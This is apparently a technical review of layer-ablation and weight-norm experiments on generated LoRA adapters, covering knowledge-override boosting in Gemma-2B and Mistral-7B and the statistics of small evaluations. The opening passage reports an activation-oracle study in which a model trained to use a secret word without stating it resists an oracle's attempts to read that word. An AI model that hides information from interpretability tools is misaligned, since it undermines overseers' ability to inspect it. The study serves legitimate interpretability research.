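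*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes a layer ablation in enough detail to repeat it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In this experiment, the other model had learned to use a secret word, such as "leaf", without ever saying it. An oracle trained on the original model could usually name the word, but one trained on the model with the secret often could not. The researchers wanted to know which of the second oracle's layers caused this failure.

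The oracles are LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The researchers divided the layers into six ranges of six and removed the adapter's changes from one range at a time by setting B to zero in every adapted matrix in that range. They also tested the intact adapter and the removal of all 36 layers' changes. For each measurement, they used 20 examples in which the model was giving a hint about its secret word, and recorded the probability that the oracle gave to that word. The table shows this probability for the intact adapter, followed by the factor by which each removal multiplied it.

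| Secret word | Intact | 0–5 | 6–11 | 12–17 | 18–23 | 24–29 | 30–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.244 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| flag | 0.253 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| leaf | 0.143 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| moon | 0.364 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| wave | 0.126 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.24 | 2.97 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

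Readers can use the intact values to convert the factors back into probabilities. Removing layers 18–23 raised the probability of "flag" from about 0.25 to 0.73, but that of "wave" only from 0.13 to 0.37, even though the factor for "wave" was slightly larger. The separate rows also show that the pattern holds for all five words, which an average would have hidden. The changes in layers 12–23 seem to suppress the secret word, since removing them made the oracles more likely to name it.

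The column for layers 0–5 shows that removing the changes to those layers reduced the probability to almost nothing for every secret word, so the changes are necessary for naming it. Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that they support the basic work of reading activations or forming an answer. But they also report that the activations enter the oracle at layer 18, so the earliest layers cannot be reading them and more likely handle the question or the form of the answer. Either way, there is no sign that these layers hold anything about a particular secret word. An override could likewise depend on some of Gemma-2B's layers for general processing, so finding that a layer is necessary would not show that the override is located there.

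Twenty examples is a small sample, and the table has no error ranges. The experiment also tested each oracle only on its own secret word. If removing layers 18–23 from the "leaf" oracle also made it much better at naming "moon", those layers would be suppressing secret words in general rather than "leaf" in particular.

### Controls

Removing nothing and removing everything are the simplest controls. With the adapter removed from every layer, the model must give the same answers as the base model. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake. This run also measures how often the grader finds the document's answer by accident. Cheng and colleagues list a deep-conflict score of 46.4% for Gemma-2B with no adapter, which is exactly its score with the unboosted adapter. The two scores are also identical for Mistral-7B and for Qwen-4B. A model that had never received the Lyon sentence would not answer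 Lyon that often, so these are probably the adapter's scores, mislabeled.

Removing the changes to any nine layers could bring back some pretrained answers, so a result for the late layers needs to be compared with results for random groups of nine. A few dozen random draws from the roughly 3.1 million ways to choose nine of 26 layers would give a usable range. Random groups are usually scattered through the network, while the late layers form a block, so the comparison should also include the other blocks of nine consecutive layers.

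Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison for boosting on 30 deep-conflict questions. Boosting the quarter of the layers with the largest weight changes gave 43% accuracy (13 questions). Random quarters averaged 31.3% over five draws (about nine questions), and the quarter with the smallest changes gave 23% (seven questions). They describe this last score as below the unboosted adapter's, apparently comparing it with the adapter's 46.4% on all 69 questions. In another of their tests on 30 deep conflicts, the unboosted adapter also scored 23%, so boosting the smallest changes probably had no effect. The comparison supports choosing large changes to boost, but it doesn't show that removing them would do more harm than removing a random quarter.

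Groups with the same number of layers can differ in how much weight change they contain. If the late layers had larger changes than the rest, removing them might do more harm for that reason alone. An experimenter can check this by comparing groups whose changes have the same total norm, even if the groups have different numbers of layers. The experimenter can also shrink the changes in the group with the larger total, rather than remove them completely, so that the same amount is taken from both groups.

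Generated adapters need one more control because so much of their content is the same for every document. Swadha and colleagues measured this in adapters that a different hypernetwork had generated from documents describing skills. The average cosine similarity between the adapters for two different skills was 0.88, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the average adapter left only 11.6% of their combined squared size. Setting B to zero removes this shared part along with the part specific to the Lyon sentence. An experimenter could instead replace the changes in the chosen layers with those generated from a text about sourdough. If the model still answered Lyon after this swap but not after the removal, the override would depend on the shared part of the adapter in those layers, and the information about Lyon would have to come from elsewhere.

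The last control is a task that the removal should not affect. Ordinary questions, such as which planet is the largest, test whether the model still works. Questions about novel facts are more informative because the model needs the adapter to answer them but has no strong prior to override. If removing the adapter's changes to the late layers also stopped the model from correctly answering when ZephyrTech was founded, those layers would be necessary for using the adapter's facts in general, not just for overriding old ones.

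The opposite result, in which removing the late layers breaks overrides but not novel facts, would be harder to interpret. Suppose the adapter contributes a margin of 7 on both kinds of question, and 3 of that comes from the late layers. Removing them leaves 4, which is enough for a novel fact with a prior margin of 1 but too little to override a prior margin of 5. The late layers would appear to be specialized for overrides even though they contribute equally to both. To tell whether they are specialized, an experimenter has to measure how far the logits move on each kind of question, as well as count the answers that change.

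## What the size of a weight change shows and leaves out

Adapter ablation requires running the model again on every question, while measuring the size of weight changes takes milliseconds. The simplest measure of size is the Frobenius norm, but Cheng and colleagues use a score that takes less computation and can rank the layers differently.

### The Frobenius norm and a cheaper score

In symbols, the Frobenius norm of a layer's weight change is:

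‖BA‖_F = √( Σ_ij (BA)_ij² )

The multiplier α/r is the same in every layer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Cheng and colleagues avoid computing the millions of entries in BA by multiplying the norms of the two thin factors:

s_l = ‖A_l‖_F · ‖B_l‖_F

This score is an upper bound on the norm of BA. A rank-r change is a sum of r pieces, b_1a_1 + … + b_ra_r, where a_i is a row of A (an input pattern) and b_i is the matching column of B (an output direction). The norm of a single piece is the length of b_i times the length of a_i, so the score equals the norm at rank 1. With more pieces, the score can be too high because the pieces may partly cancel, or the longest columns of B may be paired with the shortest rows of A.

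In the extreme case, the score is positive even though the weight change is zero. Suppose a rank-2 adapter has a B with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and an A with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Both factors have a norm of 1, so the score is 1. But only the second component of A's output can be nonzero, and B uses only the first, so BA is zero. The adapter doesn't change this layer, yet the layer would rank above one that did change and scored 0.9.

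The score also depends on how BA is split into factors. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so infinitely many pairs of factors describe the same weight change. Suppose A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Each has a norm of √2, which gives a score of 2. Now multiply the first column of B by 10 and divide the first row of A by 10. BA is still the identity matrix, with a norm of about 1.4, and the model gives exactly the same outputs, but the score has risen to 10.1. The lowest score that any pair of factors can reach at rank 8 is at most √8, or about 2.8, times the norm of BA. For badly balanced factors there is no upper limit.

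The exact norm is almost as easy to compute:

‖BA‖_F² = Σ_ij (BᵀB)_ij (AAᵀ)_ij

At rank 8, both matrices on the right are only 8 × 8. Computing them takes about 740,000 multiplications per layer in Gemma-2B, compared with 92,000 for the score and 170 million for computing BA in full, so the score saves too little computation to justify using it. Cheng and colleagues do not report how closely the score's ranking matches the exact one, and the order could change if the factors are better balanced in some layers than in others.

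Boosting does not have this problem because it scales the product BA. Multiplying A by 1.75, multiplying B by 1.75, or multiplying each by √1.75 all make BA 1.75 times as large. Cheng and colleagues tried all three on 30 deep-conflict questions, and accuracy was 43% each time. Multiplying both A and B by 1.75 makes BA about 3.1 times as large, and accuracy rose to 67%.

### From a weight change to an answer

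Even the exact norm describes only one of three things that determine a layer's effect on the answer. For a small change, the contribution of layer l to the adapter margin is approximately

c_l ≈ g_l · (α/r) B_l A_l h_l

added up over the token positions of the question. Here h_l is the vector that enters the down-projection, and g_l is the gradient of the logit gap between Lyon and Paris with respect to the down-projection's output. In other words, g_l describes how much the gap would move if that output shifted slightly in any direction. The norm of BA contains no information about h_l or g_l.

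The input matters because A has only eight rows, while h_l has 9,216 dimensions. If h_l is orthogonal to all eight rows, A_l h_l is zero and the layer behaves as it did before, no matter how large BA is. A vector pointing in a random direction would have less than 0.1% of its squared length in the space that the rows span. The change can therefore have much effect only if the rows of A match vectors that occur when the model reads a question. Suppose two layers have changes of equal norm, but the rows match the vectors produced by "What is the capital of France?" in the first layer and vectors from questions about treaties in the second. Only the first layer's change can help the model answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France.

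If every input direction were equally common, the average squared length of BAh would be proportional to ‖BA‖_F², so the norm would be a good guide to how much the weight change alters a layer's output on average. An experimenter can avoid this assumption by running the model once on the question, recording h_l in each layer, and measuring the length of (α/r)BAh_l directly. Dividing that length by the length of Wh_l gives the size of the change relative to the output of the original weights.

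A long addition can still have no effect on the answer. It may point in a direction that later layers do not respond to, or raise the logits for Lyon and Paris by the same amount. Later layers also rescale the vector they receive to a standard length, so an addition of a given size matters less if the residual stream is already long. A norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether c_l is negative. A layer with a large weight change could be making Paris more likely, or mostly affecting how the model phrases its answer.

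The ranking's stability is another reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues computed s_l for 20 documents, including some with novel facts and some with conflicts. In Gemma-2B, the same few middle layers ranked in the top quarter for more than 80% of the documents. They see this as an advantage because it lets them use one boosting rule for every document, but it also means the ranking barely distinguishes a document that names a different capital for France from one that gives ZephyrTech's founding year. The ranking may mostly reflect the part of the adapter that is the same for every document. Subtracting the average adapter before computing the norms would show where the document-specific changes are largest.

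Comparing norms across models is harder still. Cheng and colleagues compare Gemma-2B's largest score, about 1.0, with Qwen-4B's 0.27, but it is unclear whether the 1.0 is a raw score. They scale their layer profiles separately for each document, and on that scale Gemma's peak layer averages 0.98. If the 1.0 is also scaled, it can't be compared with a raw value for Qwen. Even raw scores would not be directly comparable, because the vectors entering the two models' layers differ.

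### Two methods that boost the largest changes

Cheng and colleagues use the score to decide which layers to boost. Their simpler method, Selective Layer Boosting, computes s_l for every layer after the hypernetwork has generated an adapter, then multiplies A by 1.75 in the top 25% of layers. In Gemma-2B, that is six or seven of the 26 layers. They chose 25% and 1.75 after trying ten fractions and six factors.

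Their other method, Conflict-Aware Internalization, first asks the base model the question without the adapter and lets it generate up to 20 tokens. If the reply contains one of eight phrases such as "not sure" or "no information", the method assumes there is no prior knowledge to override and uses the adapter unchanged. Otherwise it multiplies A by 2 in the top 33% of layers. These are the accuracies on conflicts:

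| Model and questions | Unboosted | Selective Layer Boosting | Conflict-Aware Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, light | 57.8% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2B, medium | 55.7% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-2B, deep | 46.4% | 60.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B, all conflicts | 55.8% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-4B, all conflicts (factor 3) | 35.6% | 74.7% | 72.7% |

Conflict-Aware Internalization raised accuracy from 16% to 47% in the quarter of conflicts where Gemma-2B's prior was strongest. Accuracy also rose on new conflicts tested with the same settings as KID-Bench, from 50.0% to 76.7% on a set of 30 questions and from 42.5% to 67.5% and 77.5% on two sets of 40. The improvement therefore isn't just a result of tuning the settings to one benchmark.

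Cheng and colleagues report that Conflict-Aware Internalization boosts almost every question, although only 18% of the questions it boosts need it. They also tried replacing its list of phrases with a threshold on the probability of the base model's most likely first token. At a threshold of 0.3, this version boosted 193 of 194 conflicts and 98 of 100 novel questions. Its accuracy on conflicts was 77.8%, compared with 77.4% using the phrases.

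The main difference between the two methods is therefore the strength of the boost. Raising the factor from 1.75 to 2 in the top quarter of layers brought Gemma-2B from 60.9% to 68.1% on deep conflicts. With Conflict-Aware Internalization, which also boosts a few more layers, the model answered only two more of the 69 questions correctly.

### Does it matter which layers to boost?

Boosting any layers might help, so these gains don't show that the norm picks out the right ones. The best evidence for the norm comes from 30 deep conflicts, where boosting the highest-ranked quarter of layers by 1.75 gave 43% accuracy. Boosting random quarters gave 31.3% on average, and boosting the lowest-ranked quarter gave 23%, the same as the unboosted adapter.

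A smaller test supports the same conclusion. The unboosted adapter overrode prior knowledge in five of 12 conflicts. A factor-of-2 boost raised this to nine, whether the researchers applied it to the top quarter of layers, the top half, the top three quarters or all of them.

The advantage over random layers is less than four questions out of 30 and could come from only two facts. The 30 questions were also unusually hard. The unboosted adapter succeeded on seven of them but, judging by its overall score, on 25 of the other 39 deep conflicts.

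More basically, the comparison mixes the location of the boost with its size. A factor of 1.75 adds 75% of the existing weight change. If the changes in the top layers are four times as large as those in the bottom layers, the boost adds four times as much to the top layers. It would then have a larger effect there even if a unit of weight change were equally effective everywhere. A fairer comparison would add the same total norm to each group. In this example, the bottom layers would need a factor of 4 to match the top layers at 1.75.

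The result supports using the norm to choose where to amplify an adapter. It is much weaker evidence about which layers the override requires, although the two questions are related. If the layers' contributions to the adapter margin were additive, scaling a group by 1.75 would add three quarters of its contribution, and removing the group would subtract all of it. The group with the largest contribution would then have the largest effect in both experiments.

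The counts of changed answers could still disagree, because the two experiments can change answers on different questions. Boosting can gain overrides only on the 23 of 30 questions where the adapter currently fails, and removal can lose them only on the seven where it succeeds. Suppose on the failures the middle layers contribute 2 to the margin and the late layers 1, while on the successes the middle layers contribute 1 and the late layers 4. Boosting the middle layers would then gain the most overrides, and removing the late layers would lose the most.

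The layers' contributions also don't simply add up, because a change in a middle layer may need the adapter's changes in later layers to carry its effect to the output. Removing a small change in a later layer could then break the override, even though making that change larger would not help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking does not prove which layers are necessary, so they also ran an ablation.

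### Update size and layer bypass in other models

*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between the size of weight changes and the effect of removing layers. It tested ten transformers with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and several state-space models. State-space models such as Mamba carry information between positions in a running state that each new token updates, instead of using attention.

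The researchers ranked each model's layers in two ways for each of ten tasks, including coding, math, reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. They measured a layer's "necessity" by bypassing only that pretrained layer and recording how much the loss, or prediction error, increased. They measured its "plasticity" by fine-tuning the model on the task with LoRA and taking the Frobenius norm of the layer's update. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

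The table gives the average correlation over the ten tasks, the same average without the first layer, and the result of a control that replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning. A dash means the researchers did not run the control.

| Model | Layers | LoRA | Without first layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
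| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | – |
| Mamba-130m | 24 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Mamba-370m | 48 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
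| Mamba-790m | 48 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | +0.28 | +0.29 | – |

The correlation is negative in every transformer up to 14 billion parameters. In these models, bypassing early layers did the most damage, while fine-tuning changed late layers the most. The correlation is close to zero in the two largest transformers. It is positive in all four Mamba models and in RWKV6-3B, another recurrent model, at +0.54. In the Mamba-style Falcon-Mamba-7B it is −0.02, although Abbes and colleagues write that it was positive in every such model they evaluated.

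The boundary at 14 billion parameters is not very sharp. With LoRA, Qwen3-14B has a correlation of only −0.06, which is hard to distinguish from the +0.07 of Qwen3-32B. Full fine-tuning gives a clearer −0.23 for the 14B model, but the researchers lacked the compute to repeat it on the two largest transformers.

The controls rule out some simple explanations. In the transformers, bypassing the first layer alone accounted for 62% of the total increase in loss on average, but leaving that layer out hardly changed the correlations. A rank correlation treats even a huge effect as just first place, so a single layer could never have had much influence. Dividing each update by the norm of the pretrained weights also left the pattern intact, so it doesn't come from some layers having larger weights to begin with.

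Another control matters more for Doc-to-LoRA, whose adapters change only feed-forward blocks. LoRA updates and layer bypasses may involve different parts of a layer, so Abbes and colleagues repeated the comparison with both restricted to the same part. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for feed-forward blocks. For Qwen3-8B, it was −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for feed-forward blocks. In the feed-forward comparison, which is closest to Doc-to-LoRA, only one of the two models tested still had a negative correlation.

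The necessity score measures how much the original model needs a pretrained layer, with no adapter present, so these correlations do not show whether the fine-tuned model depends on the adapter's changes. A negative correlation means that fine-tuning tends to make larger changes to layers the original model needs less. The fine-tuned model might still depend strongly on those changes. Testing that would require ablating the adapter instead of bypassing the layer.

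The study tests whether the layers with the largest LoRA updates are the best ones to train. The researchers trained new adapters in only those layers and compared them with adapters trained in only the layers with the smallest updates. For Qwen3-8B, each set had six of the 36 layers. The results below are perplexities, which measure prediction error, so lower is better.

| Task | No adapter | Six layers with largest updates | Six layers with smallest updates |
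|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 3.23 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 3.87 | 2.21 | 1.78 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 13.92 | 8.72 | 7.26 |

The layers with the largest updates did better on only four of ten tasks, and the same was true for Llama-3.1-8B. A large update in one training run is therefore a poor guide to where a new adapter would learn best.

Abbes and colleagues explain part of the mismatch through curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Near a minimum, an update's size is roughly the gradient divided by the curvature. In one dimension, with gradient g and curvature H,

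Δ = −g/H  and  reduction in loss = ½HΔ²

Suppose two layers both receive an update of size 1, but the curvature is 10 in one and 1 in the other. The first update reduces the loss by 5 and the second by 0.5, so removing the first would raise the loss ten times as much, even though their norms are equal. The formula doesn't apply exactly to a generated adapter, which isn't produced by minimizing the loss on its own document. But the adapter's effect still depends on how sensitive each layer is as well as how far the weights have moved.

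### A generated adapter with the same mismatch

The closest parallel to the override study is *FRAMES2LORA* (Suri, Baskar and Manocha, 2026), which removes parts of the adapter itself. Its hypernetwork turns a video into an adapter so that a frozen vision-language model can describe the video without receiving it as input. As in Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork reads the model's internal vectors layer by layer and changes only the down-projections of the feed-forward blocks. The adapter in *FRAMES2LORA* has rank 16.

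Suri and colleagues set the adapter to zero in one layer at a time in a model with 2.2 billion parameters and measured the change in the average log-probability per token that the model gave to a reference description of the video. Some early layers had relatively large weight changes, but removing them had little effect. Removing the changes from several later layers lowered the log-probability more. They conclude that the Frobenius norm of its weight change alone is not a complete measure of a layer's importance.

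These results appear only as curves, without the number of examples used, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain. The task also involves no conflict with prior knowledge. Still, the results show that a layer's norm and the effect of removing its changes can disagree in an adapter of almost the same design.

They also measured how far the adapter moved the residual stream towards the words of the reference answer. The movement was small in early and middle layers and much larger near the output. This is weaker evidence than the removal test for the importance of late weight changes, because the shift at a late layer includes the effects of all the earlier changes.

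Another of their experiments compares keeping and removing parts of different sizes. They split each rank-16 adapter into its 16 rank-one pieces and ranked the pieces by norm, which for a rank-one piece is exactly the length of the row of A times the length of the column of B. They tested partial adapters on 500 videos. The table gives the word overlap with reference captions, which was 0.056 with no adapter and 0.126 with the full one.

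| Number of pieces | Keep only the largest | Keep only random pieces | Keep only the smallest | Remove the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.132 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

If only a few pieces can be kept, size is a good way to choose them. The four largest pieces recover about 90% of the adapter's benefit, while the four smallest recover about a third. Yet removing the largest piece does no harm, and the score rises slightly, from 0.126 to 0.132, although the confidence intervals overlap. The largest piece is the most useful one on its own, but the other 15 work about as well without it. A researcher who ran only the keep test would probably have called the largest piece the most important part of the adapter.

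The same piece was the largest for all 500 videos. Suri and colleagues suggest that it may carry a general tendency to write captions, with the details of each video in other pieces. This would match Doc-to-LoRA, where the layers with the largest changes hardly depend on the document. In both cases, the norm may be largest where the hypernetwork writes what all its adapters share.

### Weight changes with almost no effect on behaviour

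A large weight change can also do almost nothing. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, trained only a small number of entries in B and kept A fixed at random values. They chose the entries either at random or by a gradient-based score, keeping the number the same. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely.

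Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on math problems. At several points during training, they measured the norm of the trained entries and how much the model's 25 most likely next tokens differed from the base model's. Random entries reached norms similar to those of the selected entries, but training them left the model's predictions nearly unchanged. Random entries also improved accuracy much less. With 10,000 trained entries, the 1.5B model solved 18.8% of the test problems when the entries were random and 43.6% when the researchers selected them by the size of their average gradient. The base model solved 17.4%, and ordinary LoRA reached 41.4%.

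The reason is that drift during training increases the norm just as useful learning does. With GRPO, the gradients at different training steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.04. An entry that moves up at one step and down at the next can drift away from zero without following a consistent signal. The selected entries had large or consistent gradients, so more of their movement was in a useful direction.

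The norms were similar but not identical. In a separate comparison, selected entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones. This could explain some of the difference in behaviour, but probably not a change from almost none of LoRA's benefit to all of it.

Random entries worked much better with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the 1.5B model averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks, close to the 62.4% of standard LoRA. Gradients were also far more consistent, with cosine similarities between 0.61 and 0.85 across the three models. Doc-to-LoRA's training resembles supervised fine-tuning more than GRPO, so its adapters probably contain less of this kind of drift. The GRPO result shows that a norm can be uninformative, but not that a generated adapter's norm is.

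A weight change can also be in a different layer from its visible effect. Between 70% and 98% of the entries selected for the 3B and 7B models were in the first five layers. To see where the predictions changed, Sehanobish and Lovering used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer. The predictions differed most from the base model's in the late layers. An early change can grow as later layers process it, so neither the weight norms nor the altered predictions are enough to identify which changes caused the new behaviour.

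Sehanobish and Lovering then tested their selection method on complete LoRA adapters by setting entries of B to zero. They ranked the entries by average squared gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each one. Removing the highest-ranked entries lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones in all four combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 12.2 percentage points. This ranking reflects the inputs and the later layers because both affect the gradient. They did not compare it with a ranking by size, so it is unclear how much better it predicts which parts of an adapter the model needs.

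## The experiment in which the two methods disagreed

Cheng and colleagues ran their ablation on the adapter from Conflict-Aware Internalization, the stronger of their two boosting methods. They asked Gemma-2B all 69 deep-conflict questions with the adapter intact, then with its changes removed from layers 0–8, 9–17 or 18–25. They also ran the experiment on Mistral-7B. The counts and intervals below follow from their published percentages.

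| Model | Layers without the adapter | Overrides out of 69 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 49 | 71.0% | 59.4–80.4% | – |
| Gemma-2B | Early (0–8) | 36 | 52.2% | 40.6–63.5% | 18.8 |
| Gemma-2B | Middle (9–17) | 28 | 40.6% | 29.8–52.4% | 30.4 |
| Gemma-2B | Late (18–25) | 12 | 17.4% | 10.2–28.0% | 53.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 44 | 63.8% | 52.0–74.1% | – |
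| Mistral-7B | Early | 37 | 53.6% | 42.0–64.9% | 10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Middle (9–17) | 27 | 39.1% | 28.5–50.9% | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Late | 32 | 46.4% | 35.1–58.0% | 17.4 |

In Gemma-2B, removing the late changes reduced the number of overrides by 37, compared with 21 for the middle changes and 13 for the early ones. The number of layers can't explain this, because the late group has eight layers and the other two have nine each. In Mistral-7B, removing the middle changes reduced overrides the most.

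### The baseline and the floor

Cheng and colleagues compare Gemma's scores with a baseline of 46.4%, or 32 overrides, which is the score of the complete adapter without any boost, not the bare model's. The boosted adapter produced 20 fewer overrides than this baseline without its late changes, but still produced four more than the baseline without its early changes.

The bare model's score would be a better floor, but Cheng and colleagues don't report it for these questions. The closest substitute is their test with unrelated documents, in which the model gave the fabricated answer once in 30 tries. At that rate, about two of the 69 answers would count as overrides by accident. Removing the late changes therefore eliminated 37 of about 47 real overrides, or nearly 80%. The 12 that remained are more than the expected two, so the changes in layers 0–17 can probably produce a few overrides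 without the late ones.

This floor is rough because one success in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and because it is unclear whether the 30 questions were deep conflicts or whether the adapter was boosted. In the same test, the model gave the recorded true answer 21 times and gave neither that answer nor the fabricated fact eight times. Some of the 57 failures without the late changes may likewise have been other wrong answers rather than returns to the pretrained answer.

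### Which differences 69 questions can support

The intervals in the table use the Wilson method, as do those Cheng and colleagues give for their main results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method for small test sets. In its simulations with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

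Comparing two of these intervals with each other wastes information, because the model answered the same questions in both conditions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between paired scores as

SE(A−B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. For Gemma's full adapter and the adapter without its early changes, the two standard errors are 5.5 and 6.0 points. If r is 0, the loss of 18.8 points has a margin of error of about 16 points. If r is 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 11. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons in controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

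Cheng and colleagues do not report r, or how many questions changed in each direction. A net loss of 13 overrides could mean that 13 failed and no new ones appeared, or that 33 failed and 20 appeared. The totals still limit the possibilities, so the next table gives the lowest and highest possible p-values from an exact sign test, which uses only the questions whose result differs between two conditions. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if differences in both directions were equally likely. The lowest assumes that every difference goes the same way, and the highest assumes as many opposite differences as the totals allow.

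| Comparison | Net difference in questions | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full adapter vs. early removed | 13 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, full adapter vs. middle removed | 21 | < 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, full adapter vs. late removed | 37 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemma, early removed vs. middle removed | 8 | 0.008 | 0.38 |
| Gemma, middle removed vs. late removed | 16 | < 0.0001 | 0.02 |
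| Mistral, full adapter vs. early removed | 7 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, full adapter vs. middle removed | 17 | < 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, full adapter vs. late removed | 12 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, middle removed vs. late removed | 5 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Removing the changes to Gemma's late layers did more harm than removing those to its middle layers, and the p-value for that difference is at most 0.02 whatever the pattern of answers. The evidence is much weaker for Cheng and colleagues' claim that Mistral relies most on its middle layers. Mistral's middle and late groups differ by only five questions, and even if all five differences went the same way, p would be 0.06.

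These p-values are too low because the 69 questions are phrasings of only 24 facts. Across all 72 conflict facts in KID-Bench, the boosted adapter got every phrasing right on 49, every phrasing wrong on 10, and had mixed results on 13. If its results on different phrasings were independent, about 34 facts would have had mixed results. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between phrasings of the same fact, so the 69 questions carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the margins of error should be about 1.5 times as wide. The same kind of correction, which Miller computed for three benchmarks, increased the standard errors by factors of 1.1 to 3.

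The table below applies this correction to the unpaired differences, which is the most that the published numbers allow.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, loss from removing early | 18.8 | −5 to 43 |
| Gemma, loss from removing middle | 30.4 | 7 to 54 |
| Gemma, loss from removing late | 53.6 | 33 to 75 |
| Gemma, late loss minus middle loss | 23.2 | 1 to 45 |
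| Mistral, loss from removing early | 10.1 | −14 to 35 |
| Mistral, loss from removing middle | 24.6 | 0 to 49 |
| Mistral, loss from removing late | 17.4 | −7 to 42 |

Gemma's late and middle changes both matter, and the late ones probably matter more. The losses from the early group in both models and from Mistral's late group could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues may be right that every layer group is necessary, but these scores don't establish it for the early layers. Bowyer and colleagues found that corrections for grouped questions are also unreliable on small test sets, so the intervals are only approximate.

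The score also varies with the wording of the questions. Cheng and colleagues asked the 69 questions in four other styles, such as terse, colloquial and verbose. Across the five versions, the boosted adapter's score on Gemma ranged from 59.4% to 71.0%, a difference of eight questions. Removing the early changes lowered the score by 13 questions.

A sharper analysis would compare the conditions question by question and treat each fact as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach, resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. For KID-Bench, this would mean drawing 24 facts at random with replacement, recomputing the difference between two conditions, and repeating this thousands of times. Cheng and colleagues write that they released their raw result files. If those files include every answer from the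 ablation, this analysis would need no new experiments.

The fact-level result could still be close to the 0.05 threshold. The 16 questions that separate Gemma's middle and late groups must come from at least six facts, because no fact has more than three phrasings. If six facts favored the late group and none favored the middle, a sign test on facts would give p = 0.03. If seven favored the late group and one favored the middle, p would be 0.07.

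### Gemma's largest weight changes are in the middle group

Layers 12, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 18 ranked in the top quarter for most documents by Cheng and colleagues' norm score. Five of these layers are in the middle group, and only layer 18 is in the late group. Removing the late changes eliminated 16 more overrides than removing the middle changes, although someone who had only the norms would expect the override to depend mostly on the middle layers.

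Boosting makes the mismatch larger. It doubled the changes in the eight or nine highest-ranked layers, which for most documents would include the five in the middle group. Removing that group took away most of the adapter's largest changes, now doubled, and the model still kept 28 of its 49 overrides. In the late group, boosting usually doubled the changes in layer 18 and could have doubled those in at most a few other layers.

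Because the ranking hardly varies between documents, an unusual set of documents in the ablation is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

But the list of top layers doesn't give the total weight change in each group. The changes in layers 19–25 could be only slightly smaller than those in the top six, in which case the late group's total would not be much smaller. A comparison of the two methods should use the total norm of each group, after boosting. Cheng and colleagues plot the scores of individual layers but don't report these totals.

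The score may also leave out part of the weight change. Cheng and colleagues describe a single multiplier, α/r, for all layers. In Doc-to-LoRA's own description, Charakorn and colleagues give each layer a separate multiplier that the system learns during training:

W′_l = W_l + α_l B_l A_l

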